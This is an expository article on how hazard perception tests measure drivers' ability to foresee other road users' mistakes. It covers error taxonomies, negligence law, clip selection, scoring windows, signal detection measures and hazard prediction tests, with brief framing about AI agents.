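# Can AI agents anticipate other people's mistakes as expert drivers do?

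## What it means to foresee another road user's mistake

Hazard perception is the skill of noticing and anticipating dangerous situations on the road ahead. Psychologists have measured it for about fifty years, mostly by showing people film shot from the driver's seat and recording how soon they respond. Since 2002, learner drivers in Britain have had to pass a test of it to get a licence. *Literature Review on Hazard Perception Tests* (Raftery and Wundersitz, 2026), written for Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand transport agencies, ranks it among the most important skills a driver can acquire. Much of the skill is anticipating what pedestrians and other drivers are about to do, especially what they are about to do wrong. Self-driving cars and other AI agents also have to work among people who make mistakes, so the methods psychologists developed for human drivers are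 a natural starting point for judging how well machines cope.

Suppose a man is walking along the pavement of a residential street, looking at his phone and gradually drifting towards the kerb. A car approaches at 30 mph. The driver passed her test four months ago. Her eyes have passed over the man, but he is on the pavement and most of her attention is on a junction further ahead. When he steps into the road, she brakes hard. A driver with fifteen years' experience would notice that the man is drifting towards the road and has not checked it. He would lift off the accelerator, move his foot over the brake and glance in the mirror, so the car would already be slowing when the man stepped out. If the man stopped at the kerb instead, the driver would lose a second or two.

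The man in the car's path is a hazard, meaning a developing situation that will end in a collision or other harm unless the driver slows, stops or changes course. His walk towards the kerb with his head down is a precursor, a visible clue that a hazard may develop. A child who may be behind the van parked further along the street is a latent hazard, a danger that nobody can see yet but a driver can infer.

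### What half a second is worth

Suppose the man steps out when the car is 20 m away. The car is doing 30 mph, which is 13.4 m/s, and hard braking slows it at 7 m/s². With speed *v*, deceleration *a* and a delay *t* before the brakes come on, the distance the car needs to stop is

*d = vt + v²/2a*

The second term, the braking distance, is 12.8 m whoever is driving. A driver who brakes after 0.5 s has covered 6.7 m and stops after 19.5 m, half a metre short of the man. A driver who brakes after 1.0 s has covered 13.4 m and has 6.6 m left. The car hits him at √(13.4² − 2 × 7 × 6.6), or about 9.3 m/s (21 mph), with nearly half its kinetic energy remaining.

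A driver with ordinary reflexes can save the half second by already having a foot over the brake pedal. Slowing early also works. If the novice had eased off to 24 mph when she saw the phone, she could have taken the full second to start braking and still stopped with a metre to spare.

Grayson and Sexton (2002), in *The development of hazard perception testing*, insist that responding to a hazard is different from simply reacting. Simple reaction time gets worse with age, and so generally with years of driving, whereas hazard perception should improve with experience. They trace the idea to Currie, who used model cars in 1969 to time how quickly people identified a coming collision. People who had been in accidents were slower at this than people who had not, although the two groups did not differ in simple reaction time.

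### The steps of the skill

Researchers divide the skill in different ways. Raftery and Wundersitz divide it into detecting a hazard, appraising the threat and selecting a response. Others borrow from the theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a scene, understands what they mean for the task, and predicts where they will be a moment later. Together, these schemes cover five steps: searching the scene, noticing a clue, predicting what will follow, judging how dangerous that would be, and choosing what to do.

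Drivers search the road largely by habit. In *Self-explaining roads*, Theeuwes (2021) argues that they learn, mostly without knowing it, where important things tend to appear on each kind of road, and look there first. He describes a field study at roundabouts in Finland, Sweden and Denmark, in which a stunt cyclist rode into the path of drivers who did not know they were in an experiment, while remote cameras recorded their head movements. The drivers turned mainly to the left, where traffic usually comes from. Those who did not look right typically failed to give way to a cyclist from that side. This evidence suggests that experience prepares drivers for the usual conflicts but can lead them to miss an unusual one.

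Drivers can notice a hazard early and still respond to it late. *Effects of hazard types on drivers' risk rating and hazard response* reports that many video studies have found that young novices spot hazards about as early as experienced drivers do, and that others have found that novices then take longer to respond. Part of the delay may come from how people judge the danger. Ventsislavova's *Evaluating Hazard Perception and Prediction Across Different Countries* describes two experiments, each with 153 drivers from China, Spain and Britain. In the first, drivers had to click on a hazard as soon as it appeared, and the Chinese drivers were slowest and clicked least often. In the second, the researchers cut the same clips short and asked a new set of drivers what would happen next, and the national differences disappeared. Most likely, the Chinese drivers saw what was coming as well as the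 others did but had a higher threshold for calling something a hazard.

A driver can also predict correctly and then do the wrong thing, or nothing, and a correct prediction doesn't help the man with the phone unless somebody slows the car. Gugliotta, Ventsislavova and colleagues studied whether learners, novices and experienced drivers who foresaw a hazard went on to select an appropriate response.

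### Slips, misjudgements, violations and negligence

In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, the psychologist James Reason sorts the ways people go wrong by intention. He asks whether the person meant to act at all and, if so, whether the action went as planned. If it did not, the error is a slip or, where memory failed, a lapse. If the action went as planned but the plan was poor, Reason calls it a mistake. "Misjudgement" is a less confusing word, since in everyday English all of these are mistakes. Violations are a separate category, which Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, defines as deliberate deviations from a rule or procedure.

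The man with the phone may have meant to look before crossing but forgotten because he was absorbed in the screen, which would be a lapse. If he had looked, seen the car and thought he had time, it would have been a misjudgement. A driver who sees a red light and goes through it anyway commits a violation.

The split between errors and violations also appears when drivers describe their own driving. In the late 1980s Reason and colleagues developed the Driver Behaviour Questionnaire (DBQ), which measures how often people say they do various things wrong at the wheel. *Driving behaviour in adults with attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder* gives changing lanes without checking the mirrors as an example of an error, and speeding and tailgating as examples of violations. Answers to the original 50 questions separated into errors and violations, and violations declined with age while errors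 did not. In *A quarter of a century of the DBQ*, de Winter, Dodou and Stanton (2015) pooled dozens of samples and found weak correlations with self-reported accidents, .13 for violations and .09 for errors. It is less clear whether separate psychological mechanisms cause the split. Reason and colleagues proposed this as a hypothesis, and *Network models of driver behavior* criticizes later writers for citing it as proven.

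Different kinds of error probably give different clues. Inattention often shows in where a person is looking. A misjudgement may not show until the person moves, because a pedestrian who looks straight at an oncoming car but misreads its speed looks just like one who is going to wait. A violation often has a visible motive, as when an impatient driver is stuck behind a slow tractor.

People can foresee errors because, as Reason writes, errors take recurrent and predictable forms, and the same situations lead different people into error. Train drivers sometimes read a red signal as green because they are used to seeing green there. British studies of trains that passed red signals traced a very large share of the cases to a small number of signals, which suggests that the placement of those signals mattered more than any group of careless drivers. Someone who knows such a place can expect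 the error without knowing anything about the person who will make it.

Negligence is a legal idea that cuts across Reason's categories. Judges in England compare what a person did with what a reasonably careful person would have done, so either a slip or a misjudgement can be negligent. The same standard governs how far drivers have to allow for the carelessness of others. Tinkler (2025) explains it in *Radoslav Pashamov v Leon Taylor & Anor*, a High Court case about a farm worker who was hit by a car after he got off a bus on a rural main road and started to cross. Witnesses said that he looked right, waited for cars to pass and did not then look left. Tinkler notes that drivers must not assume that others will take reasonable care. They have to take precautions if a reasonably careful driver would have seen a real risk, but they have no duty to take extraordinary precautions against a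 "mere possibility" that would not have occurred to such a driver. A judge may not apply the standard of an ideal driver or rely on hindsight.

Whether a mistake is a real risk or a mere possibility depends largely on how often people make it. Lord du Parcq said in 1948 that a prudent man guards against the negligence of others "when experience shows negligence to be common". Farrar's Building's *Contributory Negligence*, a guide from a set of barristers' chambers, quotes him alongside a 2010 case, *Boardman v MoD*. The court in that case expected a driver to allow for children, who may act without thinking, but not to foresee the folly of other road users. Circumstances can make mistakes by adults more likely too. Solicitors Journal's *RTA*, a round-up of road traffic cases, uses *Sedge v Prime* (2011) to show the need to anticipate danger. Late on a Friday night in June, a driver approached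 a high street in Kent at 40 to 50 mph, with revellers by the road and a 20 mph zone just ahead, and a young man holding a glass of lager stepped out without looking. No driver could have known that this particular man would step out, but the hour and the crowd made it likely enough that somebody would.

Foreseeable negligence is carelessness by another person that a reasonable observer would expect often enough to allow for. Hazard perception tests do not separate it from other hazards. In *Hazard prediction discriminates between novice and experienced drivers*, Crundall (2016) told participants that a hazard was an object or event that could raise the risk of a crash unless the driver braked or steered. This definition does not mention fault. Some of his clips show plain carelessness, such as a pedestrian who steps out without looking. Others show oncoming traffic hidden by a maintenance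 truck, or a girl whose friends push her into the road. The official British guidance gives the example of a parked car whose driver indicates and then pulls out, as a driver in that position is supposed to do, so a hazard can arise without either road user being at fault. A total score on such a test combines skill at foreseeing errors with skill at foreseeing lawful behaviour, and does not measure the first skill separately.

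### Clues from people and clues from places

Crundall divides hazards by the kind of clue that comes before them. In what he calls behavioural prediction, the clue is the behaviour of the same person or vehicle that becomes the hazard. He gives the example of a woman pushing a bicycle along the pavement. At first her behaviour offers almost no clue. Then a zebra crossing comes into view, she glances over her shoulder, and she turns towards it. In environmental prediction, the surroundings hide the hazard until the last moment, so the driver has to predict it from the surroundings themselves. A high-sided van at the kerb, for instance, could conceal someone about to step out. The man with the phone is a case of behavioural prediction, and the child behind the van is a case of environmental prediction.

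Environmental clues, such as a van that could hide a pedestrian, are less direct than seeing the pedestrian, but they give the driver a better idea of when to look. A visible pedestrian on the pavement may step out at any moment, so the driver has to keep checking. The van matters only when the car is close enough that someone emerging from behind it would force the driver to brake or swerve.

Crundall showed 15 novice and 15 experienced drivers ten clips of behavioural hazards and ten of environmental ones. Each clip went black just before the hazard, and the drivers said what the hazard was, where it was and what would happen next. They scored an average of 79.7% on the behavioural clips and 61.4% on the environmental ones. The experienced drivers did about equally well on both, while the novices did much worse on the environmental clips. The advantage of experience on the behavioural clips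 was marginal (p = 0.05).

Ten clips of each kind is a small sample, and some of the gap may come from the particular scenes. But in an earlier simulator study, *Some hazards are more attractive than others* (Crundall, Chapman and colleagues, 2012), learners were also especially likely to miss hazards that the surroundings obscured. Crundall offers several explanations: the link between a van and a pedestrian is indirect, such events may be rarer, and British training and test materials may have concentrated on behavioural hazards. On any of these accounts, novices are better at anticipating what someone visibly about to act will do than at inferring that a van may be hiding someone.

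### Who counts as an expert

Calling most of the drivers in this research "expert" overstates their experience. In Crundall's three experiments, the experienced drivers were all university students who had held a full licence for at least three years, with averages between 3.4 and 6.4 years. Other researchers have tested driving instructors, and sometimes police or emergency drivers with advanced training.

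A three-year threshold has some basis in accident data. Grayson and Sexton cite a study of about 7,000 new drivers in which experience over the first three years affected young drivers' accident rate about four times as much as age did. Among 17- and 18-year-olds, experience accounted for a 40% fall in that rate between the first and second years of driving. Comparing novices with drivers who have a few more years of experience therefore covers the period when drivers improve most. But it reveals much less about how well the best drivers do, and years of driving are still a proxy for skill.

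### From laboratory to driving test

Five years after Currie's study with model cars, Pelz and Krupat (1974) showed students film of real roads in a simple simulator and found that those with good driving records detected danger sooner than those with accidents or violations. Quimby and Watts (1981) tested people both on the road and in a simulator. Of the simulator measures, only response time to hazards was related to accident history, and only weakly. Video then replaced cine film, which allowed researchers to work in ordinary laboratories instead of simulators. McKenna and Crick developed a test at Reading University while the British research organisation TRL developed its own, and the Australian state of Victoria prepared one for licensing and tried it on more than 3,000 people. Turning research tests into an official exam was difficult. The written instructions for TRL's original test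 ran to over 800 words, and tests that the National Foundation for Educational Research produced for the British licensing system were statistically reliable but showed no association with accidents in later studies. TRL went back to the items that best separated experienced from inexperienced drivers, found that they required good scanning and anticipation, and filmed similar ones. Britain added hazard perception to its theory test at the end of 2002, and in January 2015 the licensing agency replaced the filmed clips with computer-generated ones.

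## Building and scoring a test of how early drivers respond

In a response-time test, people press a button, click or touch the screen as soon as they notice a developing hazard in a film. If the film shows the man drifting towards the kerb with his phone, a skilled driver should respond while the man is still on the pavement, but a novice might not respond until the man steps off it. The test's designers have to decide which scenes to show, what to tell people and which responses to count, and each decision affects who scores well.

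Wetton, Hill and Horswill published five principles for this work in 2011, when they developed a test for use in driver licensing. As Raftery and Wundersitz summarize them:

- The test should measure hazard perception and nothing else.
- It should separate people by that skill and not by how fast they react, so each clip needs enough early clues for a good driver to work out what is coming.
- The clips should show genuine driving. Staged or computer-generated scenes may lack the clues that come before a real hazard, and may favour drivers who resemble the people who made them.
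- The instructions should define a hazard unambiguously and explain when to respond.
- The scoring should pick out inappropriate responses and attempts to cheat.

The British test does not follow the principle that clips should show genuine driving. TRL staged scenes for its prototypes, and the clips that candidates see today are computer-generated.

### Collecting the clips

In *Adapting hazard perception testing to the Czech driving context*, Ventsislavova, Sucha and colleagues (2026) describe building a test from unstaged film. In October 2022 an experienced driver toured the Czech Republic with four cameras in the car and recorded about 17 hours of daylight driving in clear weather. The researchers found 79 scenes in which the driver had to brake or swerve, and shortlisted 37. Nine specialists in transport psychology and road safety then spent ten hours over two days reviewing them. They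 rejected three clips because the driver of the camera car had done something unusual, two because the scene did not look hazardous, and one because several hazards arose at once and it would have been unclear which one a test-taker's press referred to.

Seventeen hours is not much, since finding enough usable hazards can take hundreds of hours of ordinary driving, according to Raftery and Wundersitz. Film shot at night or in heavy rain is often too poor to use, and some important hazards may never appear. Grayson and Sexton describe a further difficulty at TRL, where the film crew met few hazards because they drove safely. TRL therefore staged events over three days with highly trained drivers from the licensing agency. It shot each event several times because small differences in timing decided whether a scene worked. It left out children because of the risk to them.

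TRL used a "blueprint" to choose its scenes. Each scene had to turn into an actual hazard that an experienced driver or a trained novice could anticipate. Spotting the hazard had to require looking well ahead or to the side, not just reacting quickly. The scene also had to be uncluttered, to leave little doubt about what people were responding to. Suitable events included a cyclist who would soon have to pull out around a parked vehicle, and traffic showing its rear lights as it slowed for a junction.

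With computer graphics, test makers can show a hazard without waiting for one to occur or putting anyone in danger, but the scene includes only the clues the designer thought to draw. A real pedestrian might glance over a shoulder or shorten a stride before stepping out, and the designer may not think to include these movements.

### Setting the scoring window

The scoring window is the part of a clip in which a response counts, from the first usable clue to the last moment a collision could be avoided. Experts usually propose its limits, and responses from a pilot study help to correct them. The National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER), which built the tests that TRL later reworked, recorded each press to the nearest frame, or 40 milliseconds. It counted the presses in each second of a clip, looked for clusters in which more than half the participants had responded, and checked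 the film to see what had prompted each cluster.

TRL used the same method. One of its clips shows a suburban street with traffic calming, where a cyclist comes out of a turning on the right, disappears behind a van and reappears in the path of the car. Presses bunched around 26 seconds into the clip. TRL opened the scoring window when the cyclist first came into view, so a driver who spotted him then could score before he reappeared.

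Test builders differ over when to close the scoring window. TRL closed it once the hazard had become obvious, while Ventsislavova and colleagues closed it when an effective response would no longer have been possible. A driver who responds after the hazard has become obvious, but still in time to stop, could therefore score a point under the second rule but not under the first.

The length of the window varies too. NFER's windows ran from one second to seven, depending on how quickly the hazard developed, and the Czech ones from 1.84 to 6.65 seconds. Researchers at Reading University had averaged people's response times, which gives more weight to hazards that develop slowly. NFER avoided this by dividing each window into five equal segments and awarding five points for a response in the first segment, down to one point in the last. Every hazard then has the same maximum score, but each segment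 lasts 0.2 seconds in the shortest window and 1.4 seconds in the longest, so a half-second delay could lose a candidate two or three points on one clip and none on another.

### Telling people what a hazard is

NFER told participants that a hazard was something a driver should keep an eye on because it could lead to an accident, so a cautious person could reasonably press for every parked van. TRL described a hazard as a situation in which a driver may have to brake or take avoiding action, and asked people to press when they became aware that one might be developing. Other researchers ask about "traffic conflicts", meaning events that may end in a collision with another road user unless the driver slows or steers. Raftery and Wundersitz point out that this wording excludes sharp bends, fog and slippery surfaces.

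Changing a test's instructions can change the skill it measures. The Australian state of Victoria introduced a test in which people touched the screen if and when they would begin a manoeuvre, such as overtaking or pulling into a gap in traffic. Grayson and Sexton cite work by McKenna and Horswill, who tested the same drivers on overtaking, gap acceptance, following distance and hazard perception. Performance on the four tests was largely unrelated, so a driver's willingness to pull into a gap is a poor guide to how early that driver notices a hazard.

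Instructions can also make scores on a driving test depend on reading ability. Native English speakers scored higher than others on the NFER tests, and people who had problems reading English scored lower. NFER's researchers suspected that some participants had not fully understood the task, but had no other evidence for this. Britain's licensing agency later had the psychologist Peter Chapman check its definition of a hazard, and adopted parts of a new wording in January 2015, according to the University of Nottingham's *Making Britain's Roads Safe*.

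### Keeping the clips that work

Researchers next try the clips on novices and experienced drivers and drop the ones that don't produce the expected results. Raftery and Wundersitz list some typical rules. One is to keep a clip only if at least 85% of experienced drivers find the hazard, since a hazard they miss may be unclear or badly filmed. Another is to keep it only if the two groups' average response times differ by at least 200 milliseconds, though some teams require a statistically significant difference instead.

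These rules make the test circular. If a team keeps clips because they separate the groups, the finished test will separate those same groups, even if the clips measure no skill. Suppose a team pilots 60 clips on which experience makes no difference to scores, using 20 novices and 20 experienced drivers. If scores on each clip have a standard deviation of 1.5 points out of 5, the gap between the group averages on any one clip has a standard error of 1.5 × √(2/20), or about 0.47 points. If the chance gaps are independent across clips, the 15 clips that most favour the experienced drivers will show an average gap of about 0.6 points. On a test of those 15 clips, marked out of 75, those same experienced drivers will score about 9 points higher than the novices. With 40 new drivers, the expected gap on the same test is zero.

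Scialfa, Deschênes and colleagues (2011), in *A hazard perception test for novice drivers*, compared novices with experienced drivers of similar age. The novices were slower to respond, even after allowing for age and simple reaction time. The effect of experience grew when they selected the 18 scenes with larger gaps between the groups. The gap across the full set is good evidence that experience matters, but its growth is weaker evidence that the 18 scenes are better than the rest, because selecting scenes by the size of the gap tends to enlarge it anyway.

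TRL used the answers of about 450 drivers to choose the items for its two prototype tests, X and Y, and then reported the same drivers' scores on those tests. On test X, learners averaged 24.4 points, novices 29.3 and experienced drivers 36.5. Luck probably contributed little to these differences, because each group had about 150 people. On the clip with the cyclist, for example, experienced drivers averaged 2.50 points and learners 1.85, a gap about five times its standard error.

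NFER chose its test items partly because they had separated the groups in early trials, so a fairer check is to give the finished tests to different drivers. When NFER did this with its four tests, the experienced drivers scored 10.4, 6.1 and 6.3 points higher on three of them and 1.4 points lower on the fourth, a difference small enough to be chance. Some items that separated the groups in the other tests did not do so in the fourth, and nobody found out why.

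The Czech test has passed such a check. The pilot for its response-time version had 19 participants, and only three of the 31 clips showed a significant difference between the groups. A panel of six specialists therefore chose the final 18 clips by also considering the size of the differences, the picture quality and the relevance of each hazard. The researchers then tested 119 other drivers. Experienced drivers averaged 3.01 points out of 5 per hazard and novices 2.10. The experienced drivers were much older, at 40 on average against 18, but slower reactions with age should have lowered their scores.

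Testing new drivers does not remove every effect of selection, because test developers usually discard clips on which novices do better than experienced drivers. A finished test is therefore little evidence of how often experience makes no difference on real roads, or makes drivers worse.

### Scoring the British test

Candidates for a car licence in Britain watch 14 video clips. Each clip contains one developing hazard, except for one that contains two, according to the government's guidance, *Hazard perception test*. The 15 hazards are worth up to five points each, for a maximum of 75. The pass mark is 44, according to *Pass mark and test result*. Prospective driving instructors take a test of the same length but need 57 points, according to the licensing agency's announcement, *Hazard perception clips get a modern makeover*. Lorry and bus drivers face 20 hazards and need 67 points out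 of 100.

If a scoring window opens at time *a* and closes at time *b*, and the candidate's first press inside it comes at time *t*, then

*points = 5 − ⌊5(t − a)/(b − a)⌋*

where the half-brackets mean "round down". Take an invented candidate, Amy, and an invented clip in which a parked van pulls out. The window opens at 20.0 seconds, when the van's indicator starts to flash, and closes at 25.0. Amy sees the driver climb in and presses at 18.7 seconds, which earns her nothing. She presses again at 21.4 seconds. Five times 1.4, divided by 5, is 1.4, which rounds down to 1, so she scores 4.

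Her results for the whole test might look like this:

| Points for the hazard | Number of hazards | Total points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **All** | **15** | **43** |

Amy fails by one point. Suppose that on one of the two hazards where she scored zero, she pressed half a second before the window opened and saw no reason to press again. A second press at any time in the window would have earned her at least one point, and she would have passed.

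A candidate who always responds in the middle segment scores 45 and passes. A candidate who gets eight fives and a four but misses the other six hazards scores 44 and also passes. You can't tell from the total whether a driver is consistently average or does very well on most hazards and misses the rest.

Candidates lose no marks for pressing at the wrong moment, so they can press at the first hint of trouble and again as it develops. To prevent abuse, the agency gives zero to anyone who clicks continuously or in a pattern. For Northern Ireland, nidirect's *Preparing for the theory test* explains that the zero applies to the clip where this happens and that candidates are notified in a box at the end of it. NFER set a limit of eight presses for a clip with one hazard and 15 for a clip with several. Raftery and Wundersitz suggest recording a single response per item, which would stop people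 gaming the test but would also leave someone like Amy with no marks for the van.

### Replacing film with computer graphics

The computer-generated clips of 2015 showed the same situations as the films, with clearer pictures and newer cars, and the pass mark did not change. Weekley explains in *The validation of CGI Hazard Perception Testing clips* that because the new clips copied the old ones, the test should still distinguish high-risk from low-risk drivers.

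Some evidence supported the change. Researchers at the University of Nottingham had analysed data from more than 80,000 driving test candidates and concluded that computer-generated clips could be made just as good as film. Because most people taking a theory test are learners, their answers can show whether learners cope equally well with both kinds of clip, but not whether experienced drivers would do better than learners.

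Ten years passed before anyone checked this for the official clips. *Validation of CGI hazard perception clips* (Helman, Weekley and Marino, 2025) tested 105 people who had held a licence for at least ten years and 73 learners, most of whom had never driven on a road. Everyone watched 16 official clips containing 18 hazards. Each response was scored by the percentage of the window that remained, instead of on the scale of five points to one. Experienced drivers averaged 55.6 and learners 48.3, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.003). The two groups responded to nearly the same share of the hazards, 86% and 84%, so the experienced drivers scored higher almost entirely because they responded earlier.

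That advantage is modest. The study's rank test implies that a randomly chosen experienced driver will outscore a randomly chosen learner about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The experienced group was less than half a standard deviation ahead, whereas the gap on TRL's test X was more than one standard deviation. The comparison is rough because the clips and the drivers differed, but one possible reason for the smaller gap is that learners now practise for the test. As early as 2008, a large study of new drivers found that 96% of candidates used preparation material. Helman and colleagues looked for a sign of this among the experienced drivers by comparing those who had passed before 2003 with those who had passed later and had probably prepared for a hazard perception test. They found no significant difference, but the groups were small and the earlier group had also been driving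 for longer.

Learners did better than experienced drivers on two of the 18 hazards. On one, learners averaged 44.6 and experienced drivers 31.8. The researchers describe that scene as containing several unusual things and speculate that learners recognized the combination from their training materials. The other hazard was an everyday event, and the researchers had no explanation for the result. They recommend comparing the two groups on every new clip and considering replacing any clip on which learners keep doing better.

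The researchers also had the original films of three other clips, and showed about half of each group the film and the rest the computer-generated copy. Participants scored higher with the films. Experience made no significant difference on these three hazards in either format, but three hazards are too few to settle whether film and graphics are interchangeable.

### What a button press does not record

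Suppose someone watching the clip of the man with the phone presses one second before he steps out. The computer records the time of the press and awards the points, even though the viewer may have been responding to the van parked further along the street.

Some tests check what prompted a press by asking where the hazard is. In one design, the clip stops when the person presses, and they then point to what they responded to. In others, they touch or click on the hazard, which records its location and the response time together. Raftery and Wundersitz cite an argument that this adds little to a test's power to separate novices from experienced drivers, because both groups mostly find the right object and differ in how long they take. The location still matters for interpreting a single answer, because without it a lucky press earns the same points as a well-founded one. That is a bigger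 problem when the test-taker is an AI model whose mistakes may not resemble a learner's.

Even when a person presses for the right object, the response time combines several judgements. Wetton, Horswill and colleagues (2010), in *The development and validation of two complementary measures of drivers' hazard perception*, list detecting the object, predicting where it will go and deciding whether it counts as a hazard. They also built a change-detection task to help separate these processes. A driver who sees a pedestrian early but expects him to stop will press late, and the data will not distinguish that driver from one who did not see him.

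Tolerance for danger affects the last of these judgements. Raftery and Wundersitz describe several studies in which people who rated a clip as less risky also responded to it more slowly. Experienced drivers in these studies tended to rate clips as more hazardous than novices did. The same problem arose with the Chinese drivers, who clicked late but predicted well.

Conversely, someone who notices a clue that the experts missed will press before the window opens and score nothing. Raftery and Wundersitz regard this as a real weakness of scoring windows, but the researchers who have checked for it in their own tests found that it had not affected the results. Careful piloting helps, because a cluster of early presses by good drivers shows that a window opens too late.

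### Sensitivity and response criterion

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology and statistics, offers a way to separate how well people tell hazards from harmless scenes from how ready they are to respond. It requires two kinds of clip, some with a hazard and some without. The hit rate *H* is the share of hazards to which a person responds. The false alarm rate *F* is the share of harmless scenes to which the person responds. Sensitivity is then

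*d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.9) is about 1.28. The response criterion, which is how much evidence of danger someone needs before responding, is

*c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2*

A higher value of *c* means that the person needs more evidence. Three invented drivers show how the two measures can come apart:

| Driver | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
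|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 60% | 10% | 1.54 | 0.51 |
| Experienced driver, quick to respond | 90% | 40% | 1.54 | −0.51 |
| Experienced driver, good at telling scenes apart | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0.00 |

The driver who is quick to respond catches 50% more hazards than the novice because she presses on less evidence, but she is no better at telling hazards from harmless scenes. The British test could not distinguish her from the driver in the bottom row. Every clip in it contains a hazard and it does not penalise stray presses, so a driver can earn points by pressing on little evidence as well as by judging well.

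Wallis and Horswill (2007), in *Using fuzzy signal detection theory to determine why experienced and trained drivers*, tested which of these accounts fits real drivers by comparing novices with experienced drivers, and trained drivers with untrained ones. Traffic scenes do not divide neatly into hazardous and harmless, so the study used a "fuzzy" version of the theory in which a scene can be hazardous to a degree. If a scene rates 0.7 for danger and the driver responds fully, the response counts as 0.7 of a hit and 0.3 of a false alarm. The data favoured the criterion account. Novices could tell more dangerous scenes from less dangerous ones about as well as experienced drivers could, but needed more danger before they responded.

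Wallis and Horswill suggest that novices' higher threshold may apply either to noticing that a situation is hazardous or to being willing to call it hazardous, and the two would need different remedies. The higher threshold therefore doesn't show that novices see everything and are merely bold. It also affects driving as well as test scores, because a driver who sees the man with the phone but waits for more evidence before braking will reach him at the same speed as a driver who noticed him late.

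Later results are mixed. *Effects of Driving Experience and Hazard Types on Hazard Detection* also attributes slow responses to strict criteria rather than low sensitivity. It reports that people with higher sensitivity responded faster to hazards in plain view, but not to hidden ones. In contrast, *What happens when drivers face hazards on the road?* reports that sensitivity (d′) differed between learners, novices and experienced drivers in a multiple-choice test taken by 143 people. Participants had to choose what would happen next, which may have drawn on knowledge that a simple judgement of danger does not require.

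The Czech data are also evidence that readiness to press doesn't explain the whole gap. Outside the scoring windows, experienced drivers made 2.07 extra presses a minute and novices made 2.19, which is not a significant difference. If experience only lowered drivers' criterion for pressing, experienced drivers should have pressed more often than novices there too. Extra presses are an imperfect measure of false alarms, since some may have been sensible responses to minor hazards. Still, taking all this evidence together, experience probably both lowers the criterion and improves sensitivity to at least some hazards.

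### Tests that found no effect of experience

Several response-time tests have failed to separate experienced drivers from novices. Ventsislavova and colleagues list examples from Norway, Singapore, Spain and Britain. They note that the clips in the Singapore study lacked the clues that would have let a driver predict the hazard. People could therefore only react once the hazard appeared, and experience helps little with that.

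Researchers also differ on how much driving counts as experience. Some accept three years and others require ten, and a gap that is clear at ten years may be too small to detect at three. In Britain, Underwood and Chapman gave NFER's tests to a modest number of drivers and found no difference by experience. They suggested that scores depended more on the type of hazard than on the driver taking the test.

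*A comparison of hazard perception and hazard prediction tests* reports a further case, a study of Chinese, Spanish and British drivers that used clips from all three countries. On the response-time version, experienced drivers were no faster than novices and found no more hazards, but they did better when the researchers stopped the film and asked what would happen next. Raftery and Wundersitz suspect that the test was at fault, because nobody had validated it beforehand. That is a fair criticism, but it shows how hard it is for this kind of research to count against the theory that experience improves hazard perception. Researchers take a test that separates the groups as evidence for the theory, but they can conclude that the clips were poor if it does not separate them.

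Comparing both formats on the same hazards avoids part of this difficulty. In *A novel driving assessment combining hazard perception, hazard prediction and theory questions*, Crundall, van Loon and colleagues (2021) made a continuous ten-minute computer animation with ten hazards. They tested 60 learners and 60 experienced drivers, half of them on each version of the test. Experienced drivers did better on both versions, and the effect was larger for response times. Some hazards separated the groups better when people had to press a button, and others, perhaps the less obvious ones, when people had to say what would happen next.

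## Stopping the film and asking what happens next

In a prediction test, the film stops just before the hazard develops and the viewer says what would have happened next. Suppose the film shows the man with the phone, and the screen goes black as he reaches the kerb. A viewer who says the man is about to step into the road without looking gets full marks, while one who says the parked van is about to pull out gets none. A test that recorded only a button press might not have distinguished between these viewers.

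### From the clip to the score

The viewer watches a clip, usually between ten seconds and a minute long, as if driving the car. The picture cuts to black at a moment the researchers have chosen. The viewer then says or types what was about to happen, or picks an answer from a list, and moves on to the next clip without finding out how the scene ended.

A clip filmed in China for *A comparison of hazard perception and hazard prediction tests* shows how much the last few frames can matter. A pedestrian stands at the right-hand edge of the road, looking to cross, and then a turning car hides him. The film cuts out while the car is still passing, just as part of him comes back into view, already in the road. Viewers who noticed him earlier will be watching the trailing edge of the car and will glimpse him there, but others will probably miss him.

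In Crundall's experiments, participants said what the hazard was, where it was and what would happen next. Each clearly correct answer earned two points, for a maximum of six per clip, and an ambiguous answer could earn one. Someone who correctly identified the man on the left-hand pavement as the hazard but wrongly predicted that he would stop and let the car pass would therefore earn four points. Other researchers ask only what happens next and give one point or none, which Raftery and Wundersitz consider sufficient.

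Two people usually mark the answers independently and settle any disagreements by discussion. In Ventsislavova and Crundall's *The hazard prediction test*, the markers' agreement ranged from 0.80 to 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

### Why a prediction is more direct than a button press

Viewers in a prediction test say what another person is about to do, so researchers can see whether they foresaw the right event. Viewers don't have to decide whether the event is dangerous enough to respond to, and they don't lose points for noticing a clue before a scoring window opens.

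Some of the clips test almost nothing except whether the viewer can foresee a mistake. In one British clip, the driver ahead overshoots a red light, realises cross traffic is coming, and reverses towards the camera car. In another, a woman waiting with a child wrongly thinks the camera car has given way to her, gestures, and starts to cross. Other clips in the same tests show lawful behaviour, such as a bus signalling and pulling out, but researchers could separately score the clips that show mistakes.

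*An online hazard prediction test* offers some evidence that prediction scores do not depend on a person's readiness to call something a hazard (their response criterion). Participants first said whether a clip contained a hazard and then chose one of four descriptions of what would happen next. Driving experience and sensitivity (d′) predicted how often they chose correctly, but response criterion did not.

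A driver's threshold for calling something a hazard can still affect scores if the test asks about "the hazard". Crundall mixed ten harmless clips with the hazardous ones to discourage guessing, and gave zero to anyone who wrongly said no hazard was coming. A driver who expected the man with the phone to step out, but thought this too ordinary to call a hazard, could lose all six points. Asking "What happens next?" avoids this problem.

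Drivers can also do well on a prediction test and still be dangerous. *A comparison of hazard perception and hazard prediction tests* points out that some may foresee another driver's mistake and brake late to teach that driver a lesson.

### The link to situation awareness

The method comes from research on situation awareness, where the most popular measure is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). A researcher stops a task partway through, usually blanks the display, and asks the person doing it what is happening and what will happen next.

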